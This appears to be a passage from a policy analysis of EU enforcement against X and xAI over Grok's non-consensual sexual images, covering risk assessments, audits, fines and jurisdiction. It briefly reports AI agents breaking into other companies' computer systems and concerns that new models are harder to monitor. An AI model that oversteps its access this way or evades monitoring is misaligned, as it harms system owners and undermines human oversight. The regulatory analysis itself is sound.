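X was more candid about nude images of adults. It wrote that generative AI might increase gender-based violence and admitted that "there is no proactive enforcement for NCN", its abbreviation for non-consensual nudity. It therefore gave its safeguards the lower grade. Its main improvement that year was connecting to StopNCII.org, a service that turns people's intimate pictures into hashes so that platforms can block them. This helps someone who fears that a former partner will publish a real photograph, but a woman cannot use it to block a fake nude that Grok has not yet made,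 because she has no image to submit.

The August report describes the service as of about the end of June, so it could not have assessed the feature that people misused in December. X also wrote that it evaluates features with a critical impact before launching them, and the Commission's open case covers whether it did so for Grok. Neither point explains why the report omits the picture editing that the app already offered. X had also identified the risk of AI-made sexual images four months before large numbers of them appeared, and had acknowledged that it did not look for such images proactively.

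In the method for its DSA report, X wrote that nobody should use the results for "other regulatory or litigation purposes". That statement does not bind the Commission, but it weakens the case for using the report under the AI Act as well, because it shows that X did not write the report as an assessment of an AI model.

### What the auditors found

The DSA's answer to a poor self-assessment is the yearly independent audit. X has had two, by different firms.

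FTI Consulting carried out the first audit of X, published as *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024). FTI found that X had completed its first risk assessment late but had otherwise met the basic duty to make one. It was much more critical of the assessment's content, calling the process "not rigorous enough" and asking for a full assessment of each recommender system. It judged X's measures against systemic risk ineffective, partly because X did not measure whether they worked and had not adapted them to its algorithms. FTI also told X to identify and label generated or manipulated content, about 16 months before Grok produced large amounts of such content on the platform.

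FTI's criticisms were about recommender systems and moderation, and its published summary of findings does not discuss Grok. Acting on them would still have helped with a chatbot, because a company that measured whether its safeguards worked and assessed each algorithm separately would have found it harder to overlook an image generator.

According to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025), X declined to follow its auditor FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the Commission was already investigating the same duties and might interpret them differently. X then replaced FTI with BDO. Of the 19 services that had published two rounds of reports, only X and the shopping platform AliExpress changed auditors.

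*X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), an audit by BDO, reached no conclusion on ten provisions, including the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk. BDO was following the guidance of an industry group it belongs to, which advises auditors not to judge duties that the Commission is investigating. It explained that it could not see the evidence behind the Commission's proceedings. Its overall opinion was negative only because of these missing conclusions, and would otherwise have been "positive with comments".

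The audit covered August 2024 to June 2025, when X was building Grok into more of its service. No auditor has therefore published a judgement on whether X's risk assessment for that period was adequate. Albert argues that the practice removes independent scrutiny where it is most needed, and that it could last for years if it continues through appeals. BDO's caution has some justification, since an auditor can hardly be certain of a conclusion when an important part of the evidence is elsewhere. But FTI had given opinions while the same investigation was open.

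Audits have also been weak on the assessments that platforms must carry out before launching a feature. Albert found that in the first round of audits, at least three auditors advised their clients to write clearer rules on when a new feature needs its own assessment. They did not say that any particular feature should have had one, because that would have required them to decide what counts as a "critical impact". A platform could follow their advice and still decide that its chatbot does not need an assessment.

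Results appear to be improving across all platforms, with KPMG (2026) counting negative conclusions in 6% of cases in the second round, down from 11% in the first. However, KPMG itself audits platforms, and a firm that withholds its opinion on the most disputed duties will find fewer breaches of them.

### What xAI published about its models

xAI's own documents have almost the opposite focus. The *Risk Management Framework* that it published in August 2025 concentrates on two dangers, malicious use and loss of control over AI, with biological, chemical and cyber weapons as the main examples of the first. It sets numerical limits. Grok was to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, such as those about biological weapons, and to be dishonest in less than half of the cases in MASK, a public test of whether models lie under pressure. The second limit is remarkably loose.

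That month xAI also published a model card, a short account of a model's tests, for Grok 4, about six weeks after releasing the model. The tests cover Grok's written answers: whether it refuses harmful requests, whether it is honest, and how much it knows about subjects such as virology and hacking. They do not cover how an image tool responds when someone asks it to undress a stranger.

These documents cover risks that X's report leaves out. In its assessment of public security, X considered false information, the sale of weapons and the recruitment of attackers, but not whether a chatbot on its own network could teach someone to build a weapon. The Commission would not learn about that risk from X's report alone. xAI's framework, in turn, contains little about what happens when a chatbot posts public replies under other people's photographs.

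Neither X's nor xAI's published documents covered the image editor. X wrote about images brought in from elsewhere, and xAI published tests of text. Either company may have done more in private, but the published record fits the warning by Hacker and colleagues that separate assessments miss the combined effects of a model and a platform.

### How other platforms reported on generative AI

X is unusually silent about its own chatbot, but other platforms have also tended to describe AI as something that users or attackers bring to the platform.

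In a report under the EU's code on disinformation, Meta said it was gradually adding "AI Info" labels to advertising videos that businesses create or substantially edit with its generative tools. The label appears in a menu or next to the word "Sponsored". Meta thereby acknowledged that its own tools make content that users may need to recognise, but describing this safeguard does not show that the company has assessed how people might misuse the tools.

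Meta's risk assessments have a similar weakness, according to *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University. It found that many platforms concentrated on user content and neglected their own design. Facebook and Instagram, for example, treated well-being as a concern across several risk areas but did not properly consider how Meta's features might encourage harmful use. A platform that overlooks the effects of its own features is unlikely to assess a chatbot's effects any better.

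Google (2025) includes the heading "Scams and Generative AI" in the part of its report on protecting users from harm. Fraud is a real danger of the technology, but the Munich court ruled against Google over a different one, a false AI summary. A risk assessment of a search engine that writes its own answers has to cover the mistakes in those answers.

*Meeting with Snap* (2026), Better Internet for Kids' notes on a March 2026 meeting with Snapchat's owner, records the view that the DSA covers only the public part of Snapchat, such as public stories and videos. Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, talks to users in private chats. On that view, a risk assessment could leave out most conversations with it, including those in which a teenager becomes dependent on it. X could use the same reasoning to justify excluding private chats with Grok, though its terms treat those chats as part of its service.

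Even where platforms assess a feature, they seldom publish evidence that their safeguards work. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* compared the assessments by Meta and TikTok with internal documents from American lawsuits. Both companies had presented parental controls and similar tools as important safeguards without disclosing how many people used them. The documents showed that in March 2025 only 0.15% of minors on Facebook were enrolled in its parental supervision. The institute later found a similar gap for Snapchat and YouTube. To check a claim that Grok's filters work, outsiders would need to know how many requests the filters refuse and how many harmful requests get through.

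### What the Commission now considers inadequate

Two sets of preliminary findings from late 2026 show what the Commission expects of a risk assessment. In the first years of the DSA, platforms could say that nobody had told them what a good assessment looked like, which is now harder to claim. The findings are not final decisions, and the companies can still respond to them.

On 6 November the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's "For You" feed breached the DSA. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the feed recommends more videos about sadness, isolation or body image the more a user watches them. The Commission considers that this "rabbit hole" can damage mental health, especially that of minors and vulnerable adults. Its findings concern both TikTok's risk assessment and TikTok's safeguards.

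This can happen even if no single video is illegal or harmful, because the damage comes from repetition caused by the design. A platform that assessed only individual items would miss the damage.

A chatbot can create the same problem more directly, because it writes the next message itself and can adapt it to what the user has just said. By the TikTok standard, X would have to examine whole conversations with Grok, including what happens when someone returns every night in distress. It would also have to examine instructions such as the July 2025 one to keep things engaging.

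On 3 December the Commission made preliminary findings against Meta over fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, which had been viewed billions of times in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had not properly analysed how likely and how severe the risk was. It had not sufficiently assessed scammers' recurring tactics, including AI-generated or manipulated advertisements in which a public figure seems to have profited from an investment. It had not learned from experience either, since the risk stayed largely the same through its first four yearly reports.

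The Commission wants Meta to use the best available evidence on what scammers do. It made a similar point in other preliminary findings about children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram. According to The Paypers' *EU finds Meta in breach of DSA over minor access failures*, the Commission concluded that Meta had apparently disregarded scientific evidence that younger children are more vulnerable, even though roughly 10–12% of children under 13 use Facebook, Instagram or both.

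X's 2025 report would fall short of these standards, because its general remark that AI tools are spreading is even less specific than the analysis the Commission found inadequate at Meta. An adequate assessment of Grok would have to name the known forms of misuse, such as asking the chatbot to undress the person in a photograph, and estimate how often each would succeed. X would have to test the chatbot to make that estimate. It would also need results from xAI, because some failures come from the model and others from the instructions or filters.

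X could argue that its case differs from Meta's and TikTok's. Fraudulent advertising is an old problem that Meta had described year after year, while a new chatbot feature has no such record. The TikTok case concerns recommendations, which the DSA mentions by name, and neither case concerns a platform's own generative model. These differences might persuade the Commission to be lenient about an unforeseeable failure, but they would help X little with sexual images, because X had written that generative AI could increase them.

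The Meta and TikTok cases are also a reason not to rely on auditors to find such gaps. Albert reports that in the first round of audits, the auditors of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok gave no opinion on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk, because the Commission was investigating the platforms. Two years later, the Commission has preliminarily found the platforms' assessments inadequate. If X's auditors also give no opinion on these duties while the Grok case is open, the Commission will have to judge X's assessment of the chatbot without one.

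The two sets of findings would push a platform to assess a chatbot's images, its false statements about elections and its effect on lonely users. They do not suggest that X must find out whether Grok can help someone make a pathogen or break into a power station. Finding that out still depends on xAI's own evaluations.

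## What enforcement has achieved so far

The Commission has fined X once under the DSA, for breaches that did not involve Grok. It opened an investigation into Grok in January 2026 but had announced no preliminary findings by 5 December. Under the AI Act it has mostly asked companies for information, and it has announced no action against xAI. It has had less time to act under the AI Act, whose rules for models it could enforce only from August 2026, while it has had formal DSA proceedings open against X for almost three years.

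### Questions about AI before the scandal

On 14 March 2024 the Commission sent information requests about generative AI to eight large platforms and search engines, including X. It asked how they dealt with false answers ("hallucinations"), viral deepfakes and automated manipulation that could mislead voters. It also asked how they had assessed AI's effects on areas such as illegal content, gender-based violence and the protection of minors. In May 2024 it sent X another request, covering generative AI and cuts to its moderation staff.

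The Commission had therefore asked X about the relevant risks some 21 months before the sexualised images appeared. Such a request can compel a company to answer but not to change its product, and X still left Grok out of its yearly risk reports.

The Commission can press companies that give inadequate answers. In May 2024, dissatisfied with Microsoft's answers about the AI features in its search engine Bing, it issued a formal decision demanding the missing information. Under the DSA, a company that ignores such a decision risks a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover. The Commission has announced no similar decision against X over generative AI.

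According to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*, the Commission sent X a request specifically about Grok on 19 September 2025. It included questions about the chatbot's antisemitic posts, by then more than ten weeks old. When users began asking Grok to undress people three months later, the Commission had taken no public step on the chatbot beyond asking questions.

### The €120 million fine and what X promised

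The Commission opened proceedings against X on 18 December 2023. They covered how X handled reports of illegal content, what it did against material such as terrorist propaganda, and the risks of its recommender system, as well as deceptive design, advertising and access to data for researchers. The Commission finished the last three parts first, and on 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA.

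Pingen (2026), in *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*, sets out the three breaches:

- *Deceptive design (Article 25).* Anyone could buy a blue checkmark that made an account look verified, although X did not meaningfully check who was behind it.
- *Advertising (Article 39).* X's public archive of advertisements lacked clear information about their content and who had paid for them, and it was hard for outsiders to use.
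- *Data for researchers (Article 40).* X did not give researchers effective access to public data.

The decision did not concern Grok and came about three weeks before the surge of images began. But the breach on research data matters for studying the chatbot, because outsiders rely on public posts to count its images.

In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix its breaches of the rules on advertising and researchers' access to data. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X promised better search tools for its advertising archive and more information about each advertisement. It also promised to screen researchers' applications faster, give eligible researchers free access to public data, and drop the terms that forbid them to scrape that data (collect it automatically from X's pages). BSS's *EU accepts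 X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026) reported that X had already changed the label on its blue checkmarks from "verified" to "premium".

The European Board for Digital Services, which the Commission had to consult, found the proposed changes partly adequate but the audit measures too weak, so it considered the plan as a whole insufficient. The Commission accepted the plan a month later after clarifying several points that X must take into account. It also required X to carry out in full any recommendations from the independent audit of these changes. This is stricter than the rule for the DSA's yearly audits, which allowed X to decline its first auditor's advice on systemic risk by giving reasons.

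X has six months to make the changes, so researchers may have to wait until January 2027 for the access that the Commission first accused X, in July 2024, of denying them. That access will make it easier to count and study @grok's public posts, but it will not include private chats or the prompts that Grok refused, because those are not public data.

TikTok settled the case over its own advertising archive. The Commission published preliminary findings against it in May 2025, and TikTok offered binding commitments, which the Commission accepted on the day it fined X. TikTok paid no fine and had up to 12 months to comply. If both companies meet their deadlines, the time from preliminary findings to a remedy will be at most 19 months for TikTok and about 30 for X. Settling seems to have been faster for the public and cheaper for the company, though this compares only two cases.

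X has challenged the fine in court, with support from the US government.

### The investigation into Grok

The Commission took its first formal step on the images on 8 January 2026, when it ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of the year. The order extended an earlier one about X's algorithms and the spread of illegal content. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said officials had doubts about X's compliance and needed to be able to see the documents later, according to GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*. He added that the order did not open a new investigation.

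That came on 26 January. Mann (2026), in *EC probes Grok, X*, gives the suspected breaches as infringements of Articles 34, 35 and 42 of the DSA. They amount to three allegations:

- X did not diligently assess and reduce the systemic risks of adding Grok's functions to its network. The Commission named illegal content, gender-based violence, and serious harm to physical and mental well-being.
- X did not carry out an ad hoc risk assessment and send it to the Commission before launching Grok functions with a critical impact on its risks.
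- X did not assess and reduce all the systemic risks of its recommender system, including those of its switch to a system based on Grok.

The allegation about the missing ad hoc assessment should be the easiest to decide. X had to send the report to the Commission, so the Commission knows whether it received one. It still has to establish that each function had a "critical impact" and, if X disputes that its duties cover Grok, that they do. The quality of X's safeguards is much harder to assess, because officials need to know what the companies tested, what they found, and which filters they could have installed.

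The allegation about the recommender is part of the older case from December 2023, which the Commission extended on the same day. X had published the new system's code six days earlier. PPC Land reported that the Grok model had replaced complex rules on toxic posts with simpler feedback based on user reports. If that is right, X changed how it ranks harmful posts while already under investigation for its ranking, and the Commission can examine whether X considered the consequences beforehand.

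It is less clear whether the case covers Grok's written replies. The European Commission's notice mentions sexual images and child sexual abuse material, but not the antisemitic posts the Commission had asked about in September. The notice introduces the images with "such as", so the Commission could still examine illegal hate speech. The Commission did not list elections or public debate among the risks of Grok's functions, which suggests that false answers to political questions are not a priority.

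When the Commission opened its case against X, national authorities lost the power to enforce the DSA against the company over the same suspected breaches. Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán helped prepare the investigation and takes part in it, but the Commission makes the decisions. If the Commission is slow, no national regulator can use the DSA to act in its place.

EUbusiness' *Brussels orders probe into X over Grok sexual images* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying the investigation would establish whether X had met its duties or had treated Europeans' rights as "collateral damage of its service". The Commission promised to prioritise the case, but more than ten months later it had announced neither preliminary findings nor interim measures. Vergnolle, writing on 3 December, still treated the outcome as open. The order to keep documents expires at the end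 of December unless the Commission extends it again.

### The first four months of AI Act enforcement

Before 2 August 2026 the AI Office could only engage informally with companies that develop general-purpose models, but since then it has been able to compel them (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Commission can demand documents and information, test a model or have outsiders test it, and order a provider to comply or to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it, or recall it (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The new powers also cover banned AI practices, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (*EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

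The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained these powers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office now expects companies to have checked whether their models carry systemic risk and prepared their documentation. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

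The Commission required some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

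Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and there is no public report on whether xAI received a request. One reason to think it might have is that it did not sign the copyright chapter of the Code of Practice. Cornelißen also reports that the requests went mainly to companies not already in informal contact with the AI Office, but nobody outside the Commission and xAI seems to know how much contact the two have had.

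xAI had been warned well before the AI Office gained its powers. In October 2025 a Dutch privacy regulator's findings on chatbots and election advice appeared to expose early breaches of the AI Act's model rules by xAI, OpenAI and Mistral, wrote Bertuzzi (2025), in *OpenAI, xAI, Mistral get a shot across the bows*. The regulator shared its findings with the Commission, which has not announced a case against xAI based on them.

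The AI Office has pursued OpenAI and Anthropic more visibly, after their AI agents broke into other companies' computer systems. OpenAI filed an incident report under the AI Act, though the Commission would not say when it received the report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected, and what they had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

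These requests show that the AI Office can react to an incident, but none of the reported questions concerned sexual images. That fits the Act's narrow idea of systemic risk from models, so the enforcement record on models contains little evidence of how the Office would handle Grok.

Staffing limits how many such cases the AI Office can run. In mid-2026 it had about 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The EU's cybersecurity agency has helped by testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its own tests. Even so, the 40 safety staff have to deal with every advanced model on the European market, and since August the Office has also supervised many of the chatbots built on those models.

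In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups ask the EU to use its existing powers to follow up its questions with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They also point out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to have the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. That request seems well founded, because a company's written answer about its safeguards is worth little if nobody at the AI Office has time to test them.

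### The ban on intimate-image generators after three days

The Commission had announced no case under the AI Act's new ban by 5 December, but three days is too short to draw conclusions from that.

The available tests of Grok all predate the ban. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's September finding is the most troubling for xAI, because by then the company had known for weeks when the ban would start to apply. But xAI may have changed its filters since, so the finding does not show that xAI is breaking the law now.

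To test whether the ban has an effect, researchers would have to repeat the same requests before and after 2 December on X, in the Grok app and on the website. AI Forensics did something similar with @grok in January. A fall in abusive images on X alone would not be enough, since the app and website produced worse ones. They would also need to compare Grok with smaller nudifying apps. If Grok improved and the smaller apps did not, the ban would be working mainly on companies that have a large European business to lose.

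### How large the fines could be

The highest percentage applies to the newest rule.

| | DSA | AI Act: duties for general-purpose models | AI Act: banned practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 7% of worldwide annual turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher |
| Binding commitments | Yes | Yes | Yes |
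| Strongest way to stop the conduct | Interim measures; as a last resort, a national court can temporarily restrict access to the platform | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | Restriction or withdrawal of the AI system |
| Publicly used against X or xAI by 5 December 2026 | €120 million fine and an action plan, neither of them about Grok | No | No |

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly hoped for a turnover of up to $186 billion in 2025, according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). On that figure, its maximum fine would be about $11.2 billion under the DSA. Under the AI Act, it would be about $5.6 billion for breaching the duties on models and $13 billion for breaching one of the bans.

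That calculation uses the parent company's turnover, and for X the choice of company could matter more than the percentage. If, for illustration, X had a turnover of €2.5 billion and the whole SpaceX group had €25 billion, the DSA maximum would be €150 million based on X alone and €1.5 billion based on the group. The lower figure is not far above what X has already had to pay over its checkmarks, advertising archive and research data.

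The DSA refers to the turnover of the "provider" but does not say whether that includes a parent company or its other businesses. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was considering including revenue from Musk's other companies, among them SpaceX, when calculating a fine against X. X and SpaceX shared only an owner then, but they have belonged to the same corporate group since February 2026, which strengthens the argument for counting SpaceX's revenue. The dispute about who counts as X's provider is now before the EU's General Court, whose ruling could raise or lower the maximum fine for Grok tenfold on the figures above.

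The AI Act bases fines for banned practices on the turnover of the "undertaking", which can include a whole group. A fine over nude images generated by Grok could therefore reach 7% of SpaceX's turnover, even if xAI earns little. For breaches of model duties, the Act refers to the provider's own turnover, so the same argument over whose turnover counts could arise as under the DSA.

The maximum fine is a poor predictor of what a company will pay. The European Commission has to set a DSA fine in proportion to the nature, gravity, recurrence and duration of the breach, according to its notice on the Meta case. A second fine against X could be higher because it would be the second, although the breaches differ. Grok's images also cause much more serious damage than a misleading checkmark.

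Daily penalties may be the better tool for making a company change its product. Under both laws, the Commission can charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply with certain decisions. For the imaginary group with a turnover of €25 billion, that is about €3.4 million a day. The Amsterdam court's penalty was €100,000 a day for each of three companies, so once the Commission had a decision to enforce, it could apply far more pressure than the court.

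The two laws also differ in how severely they punish misleading information, which matters significantly for companies that control most of the evidence. A company that misleads the Commission risks a fine of 1% of its turnover in a DSA case, but the full 3% in an AI Act case about a general-purpose model. Refusing access to the model also risks the full 3%.

### Stopping a harmful feature before a final decision

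When a feature produces millions of images in days, being able to switch it off matters more than the size of an eventual fine. The DSA allows the Commission to order interim measures once it has opened proceedings. The Commission needs only preliminary evidence of a breach, but the case must be urgent because the service's users are at risk of serious damage. It could, for example, have ordered X to suspend Grok's image editing in the EU until the companies had assessed it.

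The Commission has not used this power against X over Grok. In January it warned that it might do so "in the absence of meaningful adjustments to the X service". X had announced its main restrictions 12 days earlier, so the Commission was in effect telling X to keep them.

TikTok's case shows how fast such a threat can work. The company had launched a programme in France and Spain that let users earn points for watching videos and completing other tasks, then exchange the points for vouchers. The Commission suspected that TikTok had not assessed the risks before the launch, which is also one of the suspicions against X. On 22 April 2024 it opened a case and announced that it intended to suspend the programme. TikTok suspended the rewards itself two days later. By 5 August, TikTok had committed to withdrawing the programme from the EU permanently, and the Commission had made that commitment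 binding.

The cases are not quite alike, because TikTok's rewards were a new, dispensable extra in two countries, while Grok is central to the plans of the group that owns X. TikTok was also more willing to settle. Still, the comparison suggests that DSA enforcement is not inherently slow when a platform launches something risky without assessing it.

Commitments from X could end the Grok case too. The Commission has since accepted commitments from Meta on how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions (European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). A similar deal with X would give the Commission safer image editing, but it would leave the suspected breach undecided, so other platforms would not learn whether X should have assessed Grok before launching it.

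The AI Act's power to recall a model sounds more drastic than anything in the DSA. Regnier said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". Before ordering any of these measures, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider, which can offer commitments.

Recalling the model would be a clumsy remedy for Grok's images because it would affect every product built on it, including those of businesses that use it to summarise documents. The Commission would also have to connect the problem to the AI Act's rules for models first. Restricting the image tool under the AI Act's new ban is more precise, and it can also cover the app and website, which an interim measure against X under the DSA might not. For the @grok account, the two powers would have much the same effect, but only the DSA's was available in January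 2026.

### Was the Commission too slow?

On 22 January 2026, before the Grok case began, Bertuzzi and Brandstätter (2026) wrote in *X’s Grok case exposes EU digital enforcement pitfalls* that the EU faced criticism for not acting decisively, although the DSA, the AI Act and national laws all applied in theory. In practice, the AI Act had almost no provisions that could be enforced against the images at the time, so the criticism applies mainly to the DSA. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, had opened an investigation earlier that month (SCL).

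Measured against its other DSA cases, the Commission is not unusually slow on Grok.

| Case | Opened | First preliminary findings | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: checkmarks, advertising and research data | December 2023 | July 2024 | 7 months |
| TikTok: addictive design | February 2024 | February 2026 | 24 months |
| Meta: scam advertisements | April 2024 | December 2026 | 31 months |
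| X: Grok's functions | January 2026 | None by 5 December 2026 | More than 10 months so far |

The comparison is not very reassuring, because the usual pace is too slow. The Commission fined X 17 months after issuing preliminary findings in its first case against the company. At that rate, a decision on Grok would come in 2028 even if the Commission issued its preliminary findings tomorrow. By then the companies will probably have replaced the models and much of the interface that produced the images.

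The Commission's defenders have three replies, the most obvious being that it needs evidence. Public posts show what Grok produced, but a case about risk assessment depends on what X knew and did beforehand, and the evidence for that is in the companies' files. The first case against X was simpler, since anyone could buy a checkmark or try the advertising archive. The Commission also expects to have to prove its findings in court. When the US government backed X's challenge to the fine in September, Regnier answered that the Commission had "a solid case" and a lot of evidence (Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

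This reply holds for the allegation about inadequate safeguards but is weaker for the ad hoc assessment. If X sent no report before it launched image editing in December, the Commission knew that in January. It could have issued preliminary findings on that point alone and continued investigating the rest, as it did with the first three parts of the older case. The Commission has not explained why it hasn't done so, though it may have a good reason. Officials may want to settle Grok's legal status in one decision, or X may have sent a document that it calls an assessment.

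Companies also have rights of defence, which let them examine the Commission's file and reply in writing after preliminary findings. The Commission then consults the national regulators before it decides. These steps take time, but they are justified because a fine could run to hundreds of millions of euros and the Commission both investigates the case and makes the first decision. If it skipped them and the court annulled the decision, X's victims would have waited for nothing. But the right to reply begins only with preliminary findings, so it cannot explain much of the delay in a case that has not reached that stage. It also does not prevent the Commission from ordering interim measures, which exist because a full procedure can take too long.

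The third reply is that X changed its behaviour before any decision. X first restricted @grok around 8 January, the day the Commission ordered it to keep its documents, and abusive images from the account dropped sharply within a week. Most of the improvement in protecting people on X came before the Commission opened its case.

It is hard to say how much credit the Commission deserves for that. X was also under pressure from several governments, the press and the public, and Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok. The prospect of a DSA fine may well have contributed, but X has never said so. The changes also came after the worst of the harm had happened. According to Creatives Unite's *The Commission Opens Official Probe Into X Over AI Chatbot's Role*, the investigation will test whether X's own measures were adequate and timely. They do not seem to have been timely, because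 X could have installed them before the launch.

X's changes gave the Commission a reason not to order interim measures in late January. That reason weakened in June and again in September, when outside tests showed that Grok could still produce the forbidden material. If the tests used Grok on X, the results were grounds for asking whether the changes were still "meaningful". If they used only Grok's app or website, the Commission would first have had to decide whether the DSA covers those services. Since 2 December, it has been able to avoid that question under the AI Act, whose new ban applies to Grok wherever people use it.

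## Which authorities have jurisdiction

If @grok posts a picture on X that digitally undresses a woman from Lyon, the Commission could act under both the DSA and the AI Act. Ireland's media regulator and data protection authority, as well as prosecutors in Paris, might also each have jurisdiction over part of what happened. These authorities would examine different failures, and often different companies.

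| Authority | Law it applies | What it can examine | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, DSA team | DSA | Risk assessments, safeguards and audits | X |
| Coimisiún na Meán | DSA and Ireland's Online Safety Code | Reports, complaints and the protection of children | X's Irish company |
| AI Office | AI Act | The model, the chatbot and X's use of it | xAI and X |
| National AI Act authorities | AI Act | How unrelated businesses use Grok | Those businesses |
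| Irish Data Protection Commission | GDPR | Personal data in training and in images | X's Irish company |
| Paris prosecutors | French criminal law | Suspected crimes | X and its managers |

### The Commission and Coimisiún na Meán

Under Article 56 of the DSA, the country where a platform has its main establishment supervises it, which for X means Ireland. But only the Commission can enforce the extra duties of very large platforms, including risk assessment and the yearly audit. Both the Commission and the Irish regulator can enforce the ordinary duties, such as handling reports of illegal posts. The Irish regulator can act until the Commission opens a case about the same breach.

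Coimisiún na Meán has been investigating X since late 2025. In judicial review proceedings over the investigation, X claimed that the regulator had unlawfully referred information to its supervisory team (The Irish Times, *X accuses Coimisiún na Meán of ‘kicking the can down the road’* (2026)). In October, X lost a High Court challenge in which it argued that the regulator was exceeding its powers in how it handles user complaints (The Irish Times, *Elon Musk’s ‘X’ loses High Court challenge handling of complaints* (2026)). Complaints matter for Grok because a woman who reports one of its pictures needs a way to object if X leaves the picture up.

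The regulator also has powers outside the DSA. In September it began investigating whether X protects children from pornography and violence, with particular concerns about age checks and parental controls (*X faces Irish investigation over concerns children not protected from pornography*, The Irish Times, 2026). The investigation is based on Ireland's Online Safety Code, which implements EU rules for video-sharing services. It may affect which children see a Grok video, but it can't establish whether X should have launched the image editor.

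The woman from Lyon could complain to Arcom, the French Digital Services Coordinator, which would pass the complaint on, so she would not have to deal with Coimisiún na Meán in Dublin herself. If Arcom suspected that X had broken one of its ordinary duties, it could ask Coimisiún na Meán to look into the matter and would be entitled to an answer within two months. If Arcom suspected that X had failed to assess risks properly, it would have to ask the Commission, and the DSA sets no deadline for the Commission's reply.

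### What the AI Act leaves to national authorities

The AI Office alone supervises xAI, as Grok's provider, and X, as a deployer in the same corporate group. National authorities supervise Grok's other deployers. If a Spanish advertising agency used Grok to make nude pictures of an actress without her consent, a Spanish authority would deal with the agency, while the AI Office would examine whether xAI's safeguards were adequate.

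National authorities also supervise many of the small nudifying apps. An app that is built on another company's open model and is not integrated into a very large platform meets neither of the two grounds for the AI Office's exclusive competence. As a result, 27 sets of authorities with different resources must supervise the companies that are hardest to find, while a single supervisor in Brussels oversees a well-known company such as xAI.

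A national authority that suspects xAI itself of breaking the rules can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office must answer within four months. The amending regulation by the European Parliament and Council requires the request to name the company, describe the facts, identify the rules it may have broken and give "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for the suspicion. If the AI Office acts, it must keep the national authority informed of major developments.

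Another article allows such a request whenever an authority has "reason to suspect" a breach, but sets no deadline for the answer. An authority that wants an answer within four months should therefore meet the stricter standard. If the AI Office still declines, the amendment gives the national authority no power to bring its own case against xAI.

National authorities can also carry out inspections in their own territory on the AI Office's behalf, and must help if a company obstructs the Office's officials. Where national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the judge can check that it is not arbitrary or excessive but cannot review whether the investigation is necessary.

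The amendment also widened access to documents for national bodies that protect fundamental rights. The original Article 77 limited this access to certain high-risk AI, but the new wording does not, so a data protection authority could arguably ask the AI Office for its documents on Grok. Such a request is hard to reconcile with the rule that information the AI Office collects with its new powers may be used only for the AI Act. The authority could avoid the problem by asking xAI directly, since the amendment does not affect the authority's other powers to request information.

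### The Irish data protection inquiries

The first serious action by a European regulator over Grok was brought under data protection law, not the DSA or the AI Act. In August 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission asked Ireland's High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot. X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August, and the case ended in September when X made that commitment permanent.

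The regulator's wider inquiry into training, which it opened on 11 April 2025, is examining whether X used such posts lawfully and transparently. The Data Protection Commission described xAI as the developer of the models and X's Irish company as the controller of the posts. (A controller, in data protection law, determines why and how to use personal data.)

The second inquiry concerns both the creation of the sexualised images and their publication on X. The Data Protection Commission (2026) announced the inquiry, which it called "large-scale", on 17 February, a day after notifying X's Irish company. The inquiry falls under four articles of the GDPR. Articles 5 and 6 set out the principles and lawful grounds for using personal data. Article 25 requires companies to build data protection into a product's design, and Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any use of data that is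 likely to put people at high risk.

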